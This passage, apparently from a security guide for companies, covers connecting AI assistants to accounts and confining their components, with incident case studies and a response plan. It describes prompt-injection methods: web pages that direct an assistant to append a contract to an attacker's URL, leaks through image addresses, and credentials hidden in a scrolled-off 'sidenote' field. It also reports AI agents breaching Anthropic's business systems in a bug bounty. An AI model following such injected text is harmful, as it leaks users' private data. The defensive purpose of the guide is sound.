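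The employee proves their identity only in step 2. After that, Google checks the token, so a thief who copies it can usually use it from any computer without the password or second factor. The refresh token is more valuable because it can work for months, and changing the password doesn't always cancel it. A thief normally also needs the app's secret to use a refresh token, but the vendor's servers use both, so someone who breaks into them may find both.

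The vendor holds tokens for all its customers, so one break-in can expose every connected account. Some services instead use an API key, which the customer copies from one service into another's settings. This method has no consent screen, and the key may never expire.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support tickets. In August 2025 an attacker stole the tokens for these connections from Drift's owner, Salesloft.

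According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, the attacker had been in Salesloft's GitHub account since March. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. When Salesloft disclosed this in September, it didn't explain how the attacker entered either system or why it kept the tokens in the Amazon environment.

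Google threat analysts Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker then exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. The queries covered customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. The attacker didn't need a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens used to get in were valid.

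Cloudflare (2025) published the times of the attack on its own Salesforce account, which the table combines with dates from Google.

| Date in 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known theft from a Drift customer |
| 12 August, 22:14 | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August, 11:11–11:15 | The attacker copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
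| 23 August | Salesloft and Salesforce notify Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Google publishes a warning |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies the customers affected |

In the days before copying Cloudflare's data, the attacker counted records, studied how the company handled support cases and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. The copying took 3 minutes 22 seconds and was finished before the tokens were revoked on 20 August.

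Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Some customers had pasted keys into support tickets, although Cloudflare didn't ask them to. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, and it saw no suspicious activity involving them. The attacker got no attachments and didn't reach Cloudflare's other systems.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, urged customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the stolen tokens. Customers who followed this advice had no reason to look for stolen data. Salesloft also indicated at first that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to enter a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's mail and file service for organisations.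 Those tokens opened only the accounts that users had connected to Drift, so the attacker couldn't use them to read colleagues' mail.

The total number of victims is uncertain. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports that Larsen spoke of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. SC Media later gave the same figure without "potentially". By September only 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). That count is probably far too low, since many companies don't announce such losses. The attacker automated the theft with a program, so stealing from hundreds of companies would have taken little extra work.

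### Vercel and Context.ai

In 2026 a similar theft affected Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, although Vercel was not a customer of the vendor, Context.ai. Context.ai offered an "AI Office Suite" whose agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026).

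Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March, hired investigators, shut the environment down and informed one customer. Trend Micro traces the break-in to credential-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February. On 19 April, after hearing from Vercel, Context.ai announced that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the servers didn't cancel the copied tokens, which work until they expire or someone revokes them.

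Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached customers' environment variables. Customers could use a storage setting to mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading it back. The attacker decrypted variables without that mark. Vercel calls these "non-sensitive", but they could still contain database passwords and API keys, so it told customers to replace those credentials.

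Neither company explains how a token led to control of the whole Google account. If the token gave access to mail, the attacker might have found password-reset links, but this is a guess.

Yagub Rahimov, who runs the security vendor Polygraf AI, described the cause to SecurityBrief UK as "One employee. One AI app. 'Allow All.'" That fairly describes how the attack reached Vercel, but Vercel had further chances to stop the attacker between the employee's account and customers' secrets. Vercel hasn't said how many customers the attack affected, but it published the ID of Context.ai's app so that other Google Workspace administrators could check whether anyone in their organisation had connected it.

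### The entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, news emerged that the security startup Cathedral had entered some of Anthropic's internal systems through other companies' software. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes AI agents gaining access in under 12 hours. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on The Washington Post's reading of Cathedral's draft findings, gives both sides' accounts most fully.

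Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. It says its agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales, and reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and internal chats about advanced models. Cathedral warns that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations.

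Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It says Cathedral didn't reach customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or the model weights. According to Anthropic, its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access the same day. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their fixes.

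Anthropic also says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the bounty's rules and didn't fully disclose what it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice. The two also describe the timing differently. Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to outside products. Both descriptions could be true if the 12 hours began after those attempts.

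Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he called this a common difficulty. Neither side mentions stolen OAuth tokens, so the case differs from Drift. It shows that a company can protect its own product well and still be exposed through the business tools connected to its internal data.

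### Connectors that forward a credential

A connector's operator can also misuse access, even if nobody breaks into its servers. Suppose the support company adds a hosted connector for its ticket system. An employee's assistant sends the connector a token that works across the company's systems, and the connector forwards it to the ticket system. Tickets appear as expected, so nobody notices a problem. But the company meant to give the connector access only to tickets, and the token also opens the billing system. The connector's operator, or an intruder on its servers, could use it there.

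Forwarding also makes the ticket system's logs misleading, because they may record the connector's requests as the employee's. Kraishan's census found this fault in few MCP servers, though its scanner missed some cases.

A safer connector accepts only tokens issued for it. To reach the ticket system, it uses the company's login system to exchange the employee's token for one that works only with the ticket system. This takes more setup because the company has to register each connector and have a login system that supports the exchange. When the company tests a hosted connector with a token for another service, the token should come from a test account with no real data, because the test reveals it to the vendor.

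The reverse mistake is to let a connector use its own powerful credential for anyone who asks. If the ticket connector has an administrator's token and doesn't check who is calling, a new employee could read confidential complaints through it. Security engineers call a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), puts prompt injection in the same category. A model connected to a user's accounts can act with the user's authority, and a stranger's text can influence what it does.

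### When two safe connectors are unsafe together

An attacker could email the support assistant and ask it to find the newest contract and include it in the reply. The attack works only if the assistant reads text from outsiders, has access to private data and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The three abilities can come from different connectors. Suppose one connector lets the assistant read a folder of contracts that only staff can edit, and another lets it fetch public web pages. Neither connector alone lets an attacker steal the contracts, because the first gives the assistant no way to send them to a stranger, and the second exposes it to malicious pages that can mislead it but gives it no access to the contracts.

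If an assistant can both read a user's files and fetch web pages, an attacker can put instructions on a page that direct it to open the newest contract and then fetch an address on the attacker's server with the contract's text added to the end. The server logs every requested address, so the attacker receives the contract. This can happen even though both connectors only read data and work as designed.

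A reviewer can look for such combinations by noting which of the three abilities each connector provides:

| Connector | Reads private data | Brings in outsiders' text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts folder, read-only | Yes | No, if only staff can edit it | No |
| Web page fetcher | No | Yes | Yes, through the address |
| Support mailbox, read-only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support mailbox, read and send | Yes | Yes | Yes |

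If an assistant's connectors together have a "yes" in every column, an outsider may be able to steal data through the assistant. A mailbox connector that can read and send mail has all three abilities by itself. The chat window can also leak data. If it displays images from any web address, injected text can make the model put private data in an image's address, and the user's browser sends that data when it loads the image.

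The company shouldn't rely on the model to refuse. In the tool-poisoning benchmark that Huang and colleagues describe, even the most cautious model refused less than 3% of the time. The models tested included o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. Current models may do better, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until something works.

Removing one of the three abilities is safer. The company could limit the web connector to a few approved sites, or give web research to a separate assistant that can't open the contracts. Either choice makes the assistant less useful, for example when someone wants to compare a contract with a supplier's current online terms.

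### Choosing what to grant

Narrow scopes help against both stolen tokens and injected instructions, because neither a thief nor a misled model can use a permission that the token lacks. Some services offer narrower scopes than others. Google Drive lets an app request access only to files the user chooses to open with it, but Gmail has no scope for a single folder. Some apps don't work unless they get every permission they request, so the company may have to give up a feature or choose another product.

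Read-only access prevents an app from deleting files or sending mail, so an employee has to send each reply the assistant drafts. Read-only access wouldn't have protected Cloudflare's support cases, though, because the attacker only needed to read them.

A separate service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, keeps an app out of an employee's other mail and files. The support assistant could have an account that opens only the support mailbox. Such accounts may need extra licences, and each needs an owner to notice when it is no longer needed. The account's permissions still matter. Cloudflare had a separate user account for Drift, which made the connection easier to shut off, but the attacker could still use Drift's access to read the support cases.

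Short-lived tokens give a thief less time, but users have to log in more often and unattended jobs can fail. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. If it had already done this at a random time each week, a replacement would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the attacker's first login and the theft 109 hours later. This might not have helped if the attacker could still take new tokens from Drift. An attacker who expected the replacement could also have copied the data on the first day, since copying it took under four minutes.

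Cloudflare also recommends accepting an app's requests only from known network addresses. This works if the vendor uses fixed addresses and tells customers when they change. The rule has to be narrow. Drift and one of the attacker's machines both ran in Amazon's cloud, so allowing all of Amazon's addresses would have let the attacker in.

Requiring administrator approval would have given Vercel a chance to stop its employee from granting "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant them without approval. But someone has to review the requests, and employees who wait too long may upload company files to the app by hand. Approval is also less useful against a breach at a well-known vendor, because an administrator would probably have approved Drift.

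Human confirmation can stop a misled model before it sends mail or deletes a file. It does nothing against a stolen token, because the thief contacts the mail service directly, without going through the assistant. People also get used to clicking "approve". Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline, two applications that connect to MCP servers, made users scroll sideways to read long values in their approval dialogs. In one test attack, the stolen credentials were in a field called `sidenote`, outside the visible part. A company should therefore require confirmation only for a few serious actions, such as mailing someone outside the company, and choose an application that shows the full recipient and message.

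Companies should periodically remove connections that nobody uses, because an old connection still exposes them to break-ins at the vendor and flaws in the vendor's software. For example, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP and that many were still unfixed in November 2026. Removing connections takes time because administrators have to ask employees what they still need, and a connection that looks unused may run a report once a quarter. Administrators should revoke access in the mail or file service itself, since deleting the app from a laptop leaves the vendor's token working.

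## Confining a component that runs on your own machines

A company can decide which files a component on its own machines can read and which addresses it can contact. Limiting both reduces the harm even from undiscovered faults. For example, a component can't steal a key stored in a file it isn't allowed to read.

Suppose the support company installs its LiteLLM gateway on the assistant's server, under the same user account. Every package in the gateway can then read the 12 secrets on that server, as can every package in the assistant. The company can reduce this exposure in stages, starting with changes that take an afternoon.

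### Why separate processes still share secrets

Running the gateway as a separate process keeps its memory separate from the assistant's, but the gateway can still open the same credential files because both run under the same account. On Linux, it can normally read the assistant's environment variables too, because processes run by the same user can read each other's.

*My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of local MCP servers, describes how an attacker can exploit a server's file access without changing its code. The attacker puts text where the agent will read it, and the text leads the agent to call a harmless-looking tool with an argument that makes the server return a private file. The AI application's approval prompt doesn't limit which files the server can open, so restricting its file access by other means helps even when the server is genuine.

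### Removing secrets the server doesn't need

The inventory showed that the publishing token and SSH key are unnecessary. The assistant can also do without the repository and cluster tokens, so the company removes all four from the server. The build pipeline can request a short-lived publishing token for each release, and administrators can keep SSH keys on their own computers.

This is the cheapest measure and probably the most reliable, since it doesn't depend on any security software working correctly. It would also have been harder for the March LiteLLM malware to spread through Kubernetes from a machine without a cluster token. By default, Kubernetes gives such a token to the programs it runs, so somebody has to switch this off.

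After deleting a credential file, the company should also revoke the credential, because copies may remain in backups, command histories or old container images. It should issue a new credential wherever one is still needed. Revoking the old one can break a forgotten script, such as a nightly job that copies files with the SSH key. Many services show when a token was last used, which is worth checking first.

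Eight secrets remain on the server, and a malicious gateway package can still read all of them.

### Separate accounts and containers

The company could give the gateway its own user account and make each credential file readable only by the account that needs it. The gateway could then no longer read the assistant's files or environment variables. This needs no new software, but one file with the wrong permissions undoes the protection. The two programs would still share a network connection, so both could reach the internal address that provides the cloud role's credentials.

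A container separates programs further. The program inside can access only its own files and processes, plus any folders that someone shares with it. The protection depends on the settings. If a developer shares their whole home folder with the container, the program can read every key in that folder. Giving the container access to the Docker service, which starts and stops containers, is worse, because a program that controls Docker can usually take over the whole machine. The program should also run without administrator rights inside the container.

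A container doesn't keep malware out, as LiteLLM's infected October images showed. A container on a cloud server can often reach the internal address that provides credentials for the server's cloud role, so the company has to block that address separately.

The support company now puts the gateway in a container with only the four provider keys and splits the other four secrets among the programs that use them.

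| Secret | Where it is after the change | Malicious gateway package can read it before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four model-provider keys | Gateway's container, with spending limits | Yes | Yes |
| Mail token | Mail connector's container | Yes | No |
| Ticket token | Ticket connector's container | Yes | No |
| Database password | Container of a small order-lookup program | Yes | No |
| Cloud role | Assistant's container, reduced to writing log entries | Yes | No |
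| Code repository token | Removed | Yes | No |
| Publishing token | Removed; the pipeline requests a new one for each release | Yes | No |
| SSH key | Removed | Yes | No |
| Cluster token | Removed | Yes | No |
| **Secrets it can read** | | **12** | **4** |

The change also creates new credentials. The assistant needs a gateway key to call models, and the gateway needs an administrator key and, if it uses a database, a database password. A malicious gateway package could read these too, but they give access only to the gateway, which the package already controls.

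The table overstates how well this setup contains the assistant's own packages. A malicious PDF reader inside the assistant can no longer copy the mail token, but it can still use the mail connector to fetch or send messages, because the assistant has to be able to do that. But the attacker loses access once the company removes the package, whereas a stolen token would keep working until someone revoked it. The connector can also enforce its own limits, such as replying only to the address a customer wrote from.

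Moving a local MCP server into a container takes some extra work because the assistant would need access to Docker to start it there. Running the server as a separate service that requires a login is safer. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test environment that uses a small proxy to give local servers a network address without changing the servers.

The company now has five containers to update and monitor instead of one server program. When a customer's reply goes missing, a developer may have to read several logs to find out why. A small team might reasonably stop after separating the gateway and the mail connector.

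### What a shared gateway changes

A gateway takes provider keys out of applications. If ten applications each call four providers directly, the company has to protect 40 copies of keys and update all ten applications to replace them. With a gateway, each application holds its own gateway key, which the company can limit or cancel separately, and only the gateway holds the four provider keys.

The same arrangement lets an attacker who controls the gateway take every provider key at once and read the prompts of all ten applications. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies, warns that gathering data and API keys in one system makes it an attractive target. Tetrate's *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* reports that in October 2026 the security company Check Point published two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway that anyone with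 an account on a vulnerable gateway could exploit.

A gateway is also a shared point of failure. One of LiteLLM's incident reports describes a memory fault in version 1.100.0 that occurred when a provider kept failing and the gateway's cache was unreachable. In September 2026, one gateway process at a customer grew to 61 gigabytes, and the customer's users received thousands of errors while the system was down. A memory limit on the container would have protected other programs on the machine, but not the applications that depended on the gateway.

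A company with many applications usually gains from a gateway, provided it protects the gateway better than it protected any single application. The support company has only one application, so it gains less, but the gateway still moves the keys out of a process that opens attachments from strangers. A larger company could run one gateway for public-facing programs and another for programs that handle confidential data, so that a break-in at one doesn't expose the other's prompts.

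### Read-only files

Most components don't need to change their own program files while they run. The company can start the gateway's container with all files read-only except for one small folder for temporary data. Malware in the gateway then can't add a startup file, replace a library or leave something behind for the next restart.

Making files read-only wouldn't have stopped either LiteLLM attack, because the malicious packages included their own startup files, which the installer had written to disk before the gateway ran. It also doesn't prevent code from running in memory or copying keys.

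Some programs fail because they expect to write logs or cached data next to their own code. Updating a component also means building a new image. Programs that install packages while running will fail too, which is often an advantage. The Australian guidance lists tools and agents that load new packages by themselves as a source of untrusted code.

If a connector only looks up contracts, the company can share that folder as read-only too, with the same limits as read-only access to an online account.

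### Short-lived credentials with spending limits

The gateway needs its four provider keys, so the company can only make them less useful to a thief. A spending limit does this only if the provider enforces it. LiteLLM can set budgets for its users, but malware inside the gateway can steal a provider key and call the provider directly, bypassing those budgets.

The period of the limit matters too. Suppose the assistant normally spends $40 a day across the four providers. A monthly limit of $600 at each would let a thief spend up to $2,400 in one night, while a daily limit of $20 at each would hold them to $80 a day. Some providers offer only monthly limits, or send a warning without stopping the spending, so the company has to check what its limit does.

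A tight spending limit can also stop the assistant on a busy day, and an attacker can use up the budget to take it offline. The company might set the limit at two or three times normal spending, with an alert well below that.

Short-lived credentials help if the attacker waits before using them. Credentials that lasted an hour might well have expired before the first known tests of stolen cloud credentials in October. But short lifetimes don't help much while the malware is still running. According to Singh, the October backdoor reran the credential stealer every hour, so it could have sent the attacker each new credential as the old one expired.

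Many model providers issue keys that last until someone revokes them. Cloud platforms that host models can often issue temporary credentials instead, but the program must then renew them, and a failed renewal stops the service.

Another approach is to keep the keys out of the component. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running coding agents, keeps raw provider keys out of the agents' environment variables and handles them at the network boundary. The support company could similarly use a proxy that adds the provider key to each request after it leaves the gateway. The proxy would become the program that needs the most protection, but it can be much smaller than a gateway and depend on far fewer packages.

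### An outbound allowlist

An outbound allowlist is a network rule that lets a program contact only named addresses. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends sending outgoing MCP traffic through a filtering proxy that permits specific addresses and kinds of request.

Such a list suits the gateway's container because the gateway only has to reach four model providers, its own database and the company's logging system. The next table compares what malware in the gateway could do with and without the list, assuming the company has already moved the gateway into its own container.

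| What the malware tries | Container only | Container and allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Send the four keys to the attacker's server | Works | Blocked |
| Download more code from the attacker's server | Works | Blocked |
| Call models with the four keys | Works, up to the spending limits | Works, up to the spending limits |
| Read prompts and answers | Works | Works |
| Send prompts to the attacker's server | Works | Blocked |
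| Send prompts to the attacker's own account at a permitted provider | Works | Works unless a proxy checks the account |
| Change answers before the assistant receives them | Works | Works |

An allowlist compares exact names, so it would have blocked the imitation LiteLLM addresses that collected stolen data in both attacks. Tetrate reports that LiteLLM told users to assume the October theft succeeded if the malicious version ran on a machine with internet access. If a gateway could contact only its providers, its keys would probably not have been stolen in either attack. This is an inference from how the malware worked, since no victim has published a comparison. An attacker who expected an allowlist would have chosen another route.

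Malware in the gateway can send customers' prompts, which may contain names, orders and complaints, to a permitted model provider using the attacker's API key. Filtering by address doesn't block this traffic because it goes to the same address as legitimate requests. A proxy can prevent this by replacing whatever key the gateway supplies with the company's own. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so the company must install a certificate in the gateway and protect the proxy's logs.

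Large shared sites make poor allowlist entries because attackers can put files on them too. Singh found that the October backdoor got its server's address from a file on GitHub. An allowlist that included GitHub would have let the backdoor read that file but still blocked its connection to the server. The attacker could have avoided that block by putting the code on GitHub as well.

LiteLLM's gateway downloads its list of model prices from the project's GitHub repository, so its operators have a reason to permit GitHub. When that list contained an error in January 2026, gateways fell back on an older local copy. Model calls continued, but users of older versions lost cost tracking for new models, according to LiteLLM's incident report. Blocking GitHub would probably have the same effect, which matters if the company uses the gateway's cost records to notice stolen keys. A proxy that permits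 only the price list's exact address would let the gateway update its prices without giving it access to the rest of GitHub.

The last row of the table may describe the most serious risk for the support assistant. The gateway passes on the model's answers, including its requests to use tools. Malware in the gateway could replace an answer with a request to email a customer's order history to a stranger. The assistant would carry out that request with its own mail access, so the attack would work even though the gateway can't read the mail token. Restricting the gateway's files or network can't prevent this, but limits in the mail connector or a person's approval can.

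To write the list, a team has to know which addresses the component uses, but documentation is often incomplete. The test environment in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* records every web request that an MCP server sends to an outside service. A team can do the same for a few days with test credentials, then ask why the component needs each address before permitting it. The component may still fail later if it needs an address that didn't come up in testing, such as one for a monthly licence check.

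Allowlists work for programs that contact a few fixed destinations, but not for a connector that fetches any web page a user asks for. The company should therefore run that connector in a separate container that holds no secrets.

### Stronger sandboxes and virtual machines

All containers on a machine share its kernel, the central part of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel or in the container software can let a program escape its container and possibly reach the secrets of every other container on the machine.

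The NSA recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features, such as AppArmor or SELinux on Linux and AppContainers on Windows. These can forbid operations that a component never needs, which leaves malware fewer flaws to exploit. If the rules are too strict, the component may fail with an error that doesn't mention the rules, so many developers turn them off when something breaks.

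A virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to find a flaw in the software that separates virtual machines, and such flaws are rarer but do exist. Virtual machines use more memory than containers, start more slowly and make it harder to share files or graphics processors. The extra work makes sense for programs that run code from strangers, such as a coding agent's test environment or a program that loads unfamiliar model files. For the gateway, the allowlist is a better use of the company's time, because a virtual machine that holds four keys and can contact any address will leak them as easily as a container.

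Isolation can also fail because the designers left something visible. *Aegis OS* hides credential files from its Linux sandboxes and lets the sandboxes reach the network only through a proxy. But the connection points that other agents use to reach the proxy are still visible from each sandbox, so an agent could otherwise use another agent's permissions. The system prevents this by requiring a different random token for each sandbox.

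The Australian Signals Directorate advises against relying on any single mechanism. The support company's measures overlap. If malware escapes from the gateway's container, it can reach four fewer secrets on the server because the company removed them at the start.

### How well sandboxes for MCP servers have worked

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of this kind of protection. The system runs each MCP server in a Docker container and gives it only the permissions listed in a short manifest file, much as a phone app has to declare that it uses the camera. The user then approves particular folders and addresses. The server's code doesn't have to change.

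In the first test, a malicious server tried to steal an SSH key. Without a sandbox, it read the key and sent it out. Blocking the network stopped it from sending the key but not from reading it, while blocking access to the file stopped it from reading the key. Blocking the file is safer, because a server that has read the key may still be able to send it out through a permitted address.

The researchers then tested the sandbox with 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their description of each case, it stopped the attack in eight cases, failed in five, and stopped only some of the attacks in the last, which combined several. The sandbox blocked a fake maps server that secretly switched to another address. It didn't block a clock server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payments went through a different server that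 had permission to make them. These were demonstration servers whose attacks the researchers already knew, so the results are better evidence of which kinds of attack a sandbox can stop than of how often it would succeed.

The sandbox caused little delay. It added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to the startup of five servers on two machines, and less than a millisecond on average to operations such as reading a file. Those times exclude downloading and installing the server.

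Writing the manifests is harder. The researchers used language models to generate them for 296 popular servers and asked the developers of 96 whether the manifest was correct. They report 80.9% accuracy, but this is based on 17 acceptances and four rejections, as 71 developers didn't reply and four were still discussing the question. They also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated ones agreed with 96.4% of the individual entries, but 20 of the 48 had at least one mistake. Most of the mistakes were missing permissions, which would make a server fail when it needed them. Extra permissions were less common but are more dangerous, since nobody would notice them in normal use.

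Judging by the manifests, about 83% of the popular servers needed to make network connections, 80% to read environment variables and 74% to read files. A sandbox that can only allow or block all network access would therefore have to allow it for most servers. The protection comes from specifying the exact addresses, folders and variables a server can use, and that depends on the user understanding the permission request.

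AgentBound's network rules have two gaps that a team copying the design should close. The container installs the server's package before the rules take effect, so malicious code that runs during installation has unrestricted network access. Building the image beforehand, without any secrets present, avoids this. The container also looks up the permitted domain names only once and then allows their IP addresses. If a service moves to a new address, the connection fails, and if several websites share an address, the rule permits all of them. A proxy that checks domain names handles both cases better.

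A sandbox can also help a team find out what a server does before writing rules for it. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*. Their source code scan found risky abilities in only two, because it couldn't read JavaScript. Running the servers in a monitored container revealed risky abilities in all nine. But five servers with different faults received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, so the monitor may have picked up something common to all five, such as how JavaScript programs start, rather than their faults. The test also included no safe servers, so it didn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms.

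The monitoring requires Linux and a container with extra privileges, so a team should run it on a machine without real credentials. The tool gives general advice, such as sharing only the folders a server needs, and a person still has to turn that advice into container settings.

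## Responding when a component turns out to be compromised

Suppose the support company learns at 14:00 UTC on 21 October 2026 that LiteLLM 1.107.0 contains malware. Its gateway runs whichever image is labelled `main-stable`, and a restart at 12:30 fetched the malicious one. The gateway's outbound allowlist probably stopped the malware from sending out the provider keys, but the company has to confirm this from the network logs. It also has to find out whether anyone ran the same version elsewhere, such as on a laptop with no allowlist.

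A company should first tell its staff not to act on their own. In May 2026, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud put malware into more than 170 packages, including mistralai and several from TanStack, which makes libraries for building websites. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, from the software company Infinum, describes how Infinum began its response by asking all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs until the security team had checked their machines. The team then scanned every laptop at once through the company's device management system and found no infections.

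### Finding every affected machine

The inventory shows where to start, but it may be out of date, so the company should also search for traces of the compromised version.

| Where to look | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lock files, including past versions | Which version each project asked for | Packages that somebody installed by hand |
| Build logs | What each pipeline downloaded, and when | Copies from a cache; builds whose logs have expired |
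| Package caches | Copies that later builds could reuse | Copies that newer ones have replaced |
| Container layers, which record the files each build step added | Malware files, even if a later step deleted them | Images that nobody listed |
| Laptops | Malware files and programs that start at login | Laptops that are switched off |

The dates to search can differ between distribution channels. In the March 2026 attack on Aqua Security's scanner, Trivy, the malicious program could be downloaded from 18:22 to 21:42 UTC on 19 March, but a malicious add-on for GitHub pipelines stayed available until 05:40 the next day, according to the company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On 22 March the attackers put two more malicious images on Docker Hub, a public site for container images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) therefore warns people who downloaded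 the affected tags as late as 01:36 on 23 March. A team that searched only the first evening would have missed the later downloads. BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) reports that users who referred to images by digest were not affected.

Malware can also remove some of the evidence that it ran. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) explains that the TanStack packages ran their malware through an extra component designed to fail installation afterward. The installer, npm, then discarded the component, so a search for it finds nothing. It is better to check the version numbers in the lock file. The security company HeroDevs advises assuming exposure if anyone ran a fresh install while the bad versions were available.

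A compromised component can infect people who never install it. In August 2026 an attacker took over keyv and cacheable, two widely used families of JavaScript packages. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) reports that the attacker also added startup instructions for the editor VS Code and the coding agent Claude Code to the project's source repository. Opening a copy of the repository in either program was enough to run the malware, so an engineer who downloaded the repository to investigate could be infected. Infected copies can also stay online for more than a week. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that 123 GitHub repositories still carried another worm's malware eight days after it spread.

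Finding a compromised version of a component doesn't show how much a team has lost. The security company StepSecurity analysed 767 public repositories after the Trivy attack and found that 45 had run the compromised code. Only five of those had directly exposed secrets that their owners had added, such as cloud keys.

### Isolating machines before cleaning them

The company should cut an affected machine off from the network but leave it switched on. Isolation stops the malware from sending out more data. Shutting the machine down would erase its memory, which may hold the only copy of code the malware downloaded.

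Isolation also protects against malware designed to do damage when the owner revokes a stolen token. Mini Shai-Hulud installed a background program that checked with GitHub every 60 seconds whether the stolen token still worked. If the owner revoked the token within 24 hours, the program deleted the owner's home folder, according to Infinum. The August malware contained a similar trap, but Marinho writes that nobody could tell what it would do, because the attacker could change the command remotely. The trap needs a reply from GitHub, so it can't go off on a machine without a network connection.

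Experts disagree about how soon to revoke credentials. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket told affected developers to rotate all secrets immediately. Marinho recommends first isolating the machine, copying the evidence and removing the malware. Waiting is risky because thieves may test stolen credentials within hours, as they did after LiteLLM's October release.

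A company can avoid most of this delay by isolating all the machines it knows about and then revoking credentials from a clean computer while somebody else copies the evidence. This is riskier than Marinho's order if the company has overlooked an infected machine that is still online. The isolated machines also have to stay offline until somebody removes the trap. If published analyses of the malware describe no such trap, there is little reason to delay revoking credentials.

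The evidence should include the machine's memory and disk, its logs and the malicious package, with a hash of each file. Marinho advises copying the trap's files without running them. One of them records when the malware started, which helps narrow the search for misuse, but the malware deletes its files after about a day. The company should save a copy of the gateway's container before removing it, because removal also deletes any files the malware wrote inside.

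### Why removing the package is not enough

Uninstalling a malicious package doesn't recover stolen credentials and may leave other malware behind, as with LiteLLM's October release. On developers' computers, the malicious version of Trivy installed a separate program that waited five minutes and then regularly requested more code from a server. At first the server returned only a link to a joke video, but by 22 March it was delivering malware, according to Aqua Security. A developer who deleted Trivy on 20 March but missed the second program would still have been infected two days later.

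Marinho recommends rebuilding any machine known to have run the malware, because a list of known malware files may be incomplete. The company should build the new gateway from an image that predates the attack, identify that image by digest, and avoid reusing old caches. Backups made after the infection may also contain the malware. Rebuilding can take hours, and a developer may lose unsaved work, so it isn't worthwhile for a machine that stored the package but never ran it.

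### Which credentials come first

Creating a new key leaves the old one working until somebody revokes it. Many services let two keys work at once so that programs can switch without interruption, which makes it easy to adopt the new key and never revoke the old one. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that staff had meant to revoke.

Credentials that can issue or read other credentials should come first. If a thief can still open the company's password store, each replacement that the company saves there is stolen as well. Suppose the malware had run on the support assistant's original server, where it could read all 12 secrets. A sensible order would be:

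| Order | Secret | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishing token | A worm can use it within minutes to infect other people |
| 2 | Cloud role | It opens the password store, including any replacements |
| 3 | Cluster token and code repository token | They lead to the secrets of other programs and the build pipeline |
| 4 | SSH key | It opens servers that hold more secrets |
| 5 | Mail token | It gives access to password-reset messages |
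| 6 | Ticket token and database password | They expose customer data |
| 7 | Four model-provider keys | They let a thief spend money |

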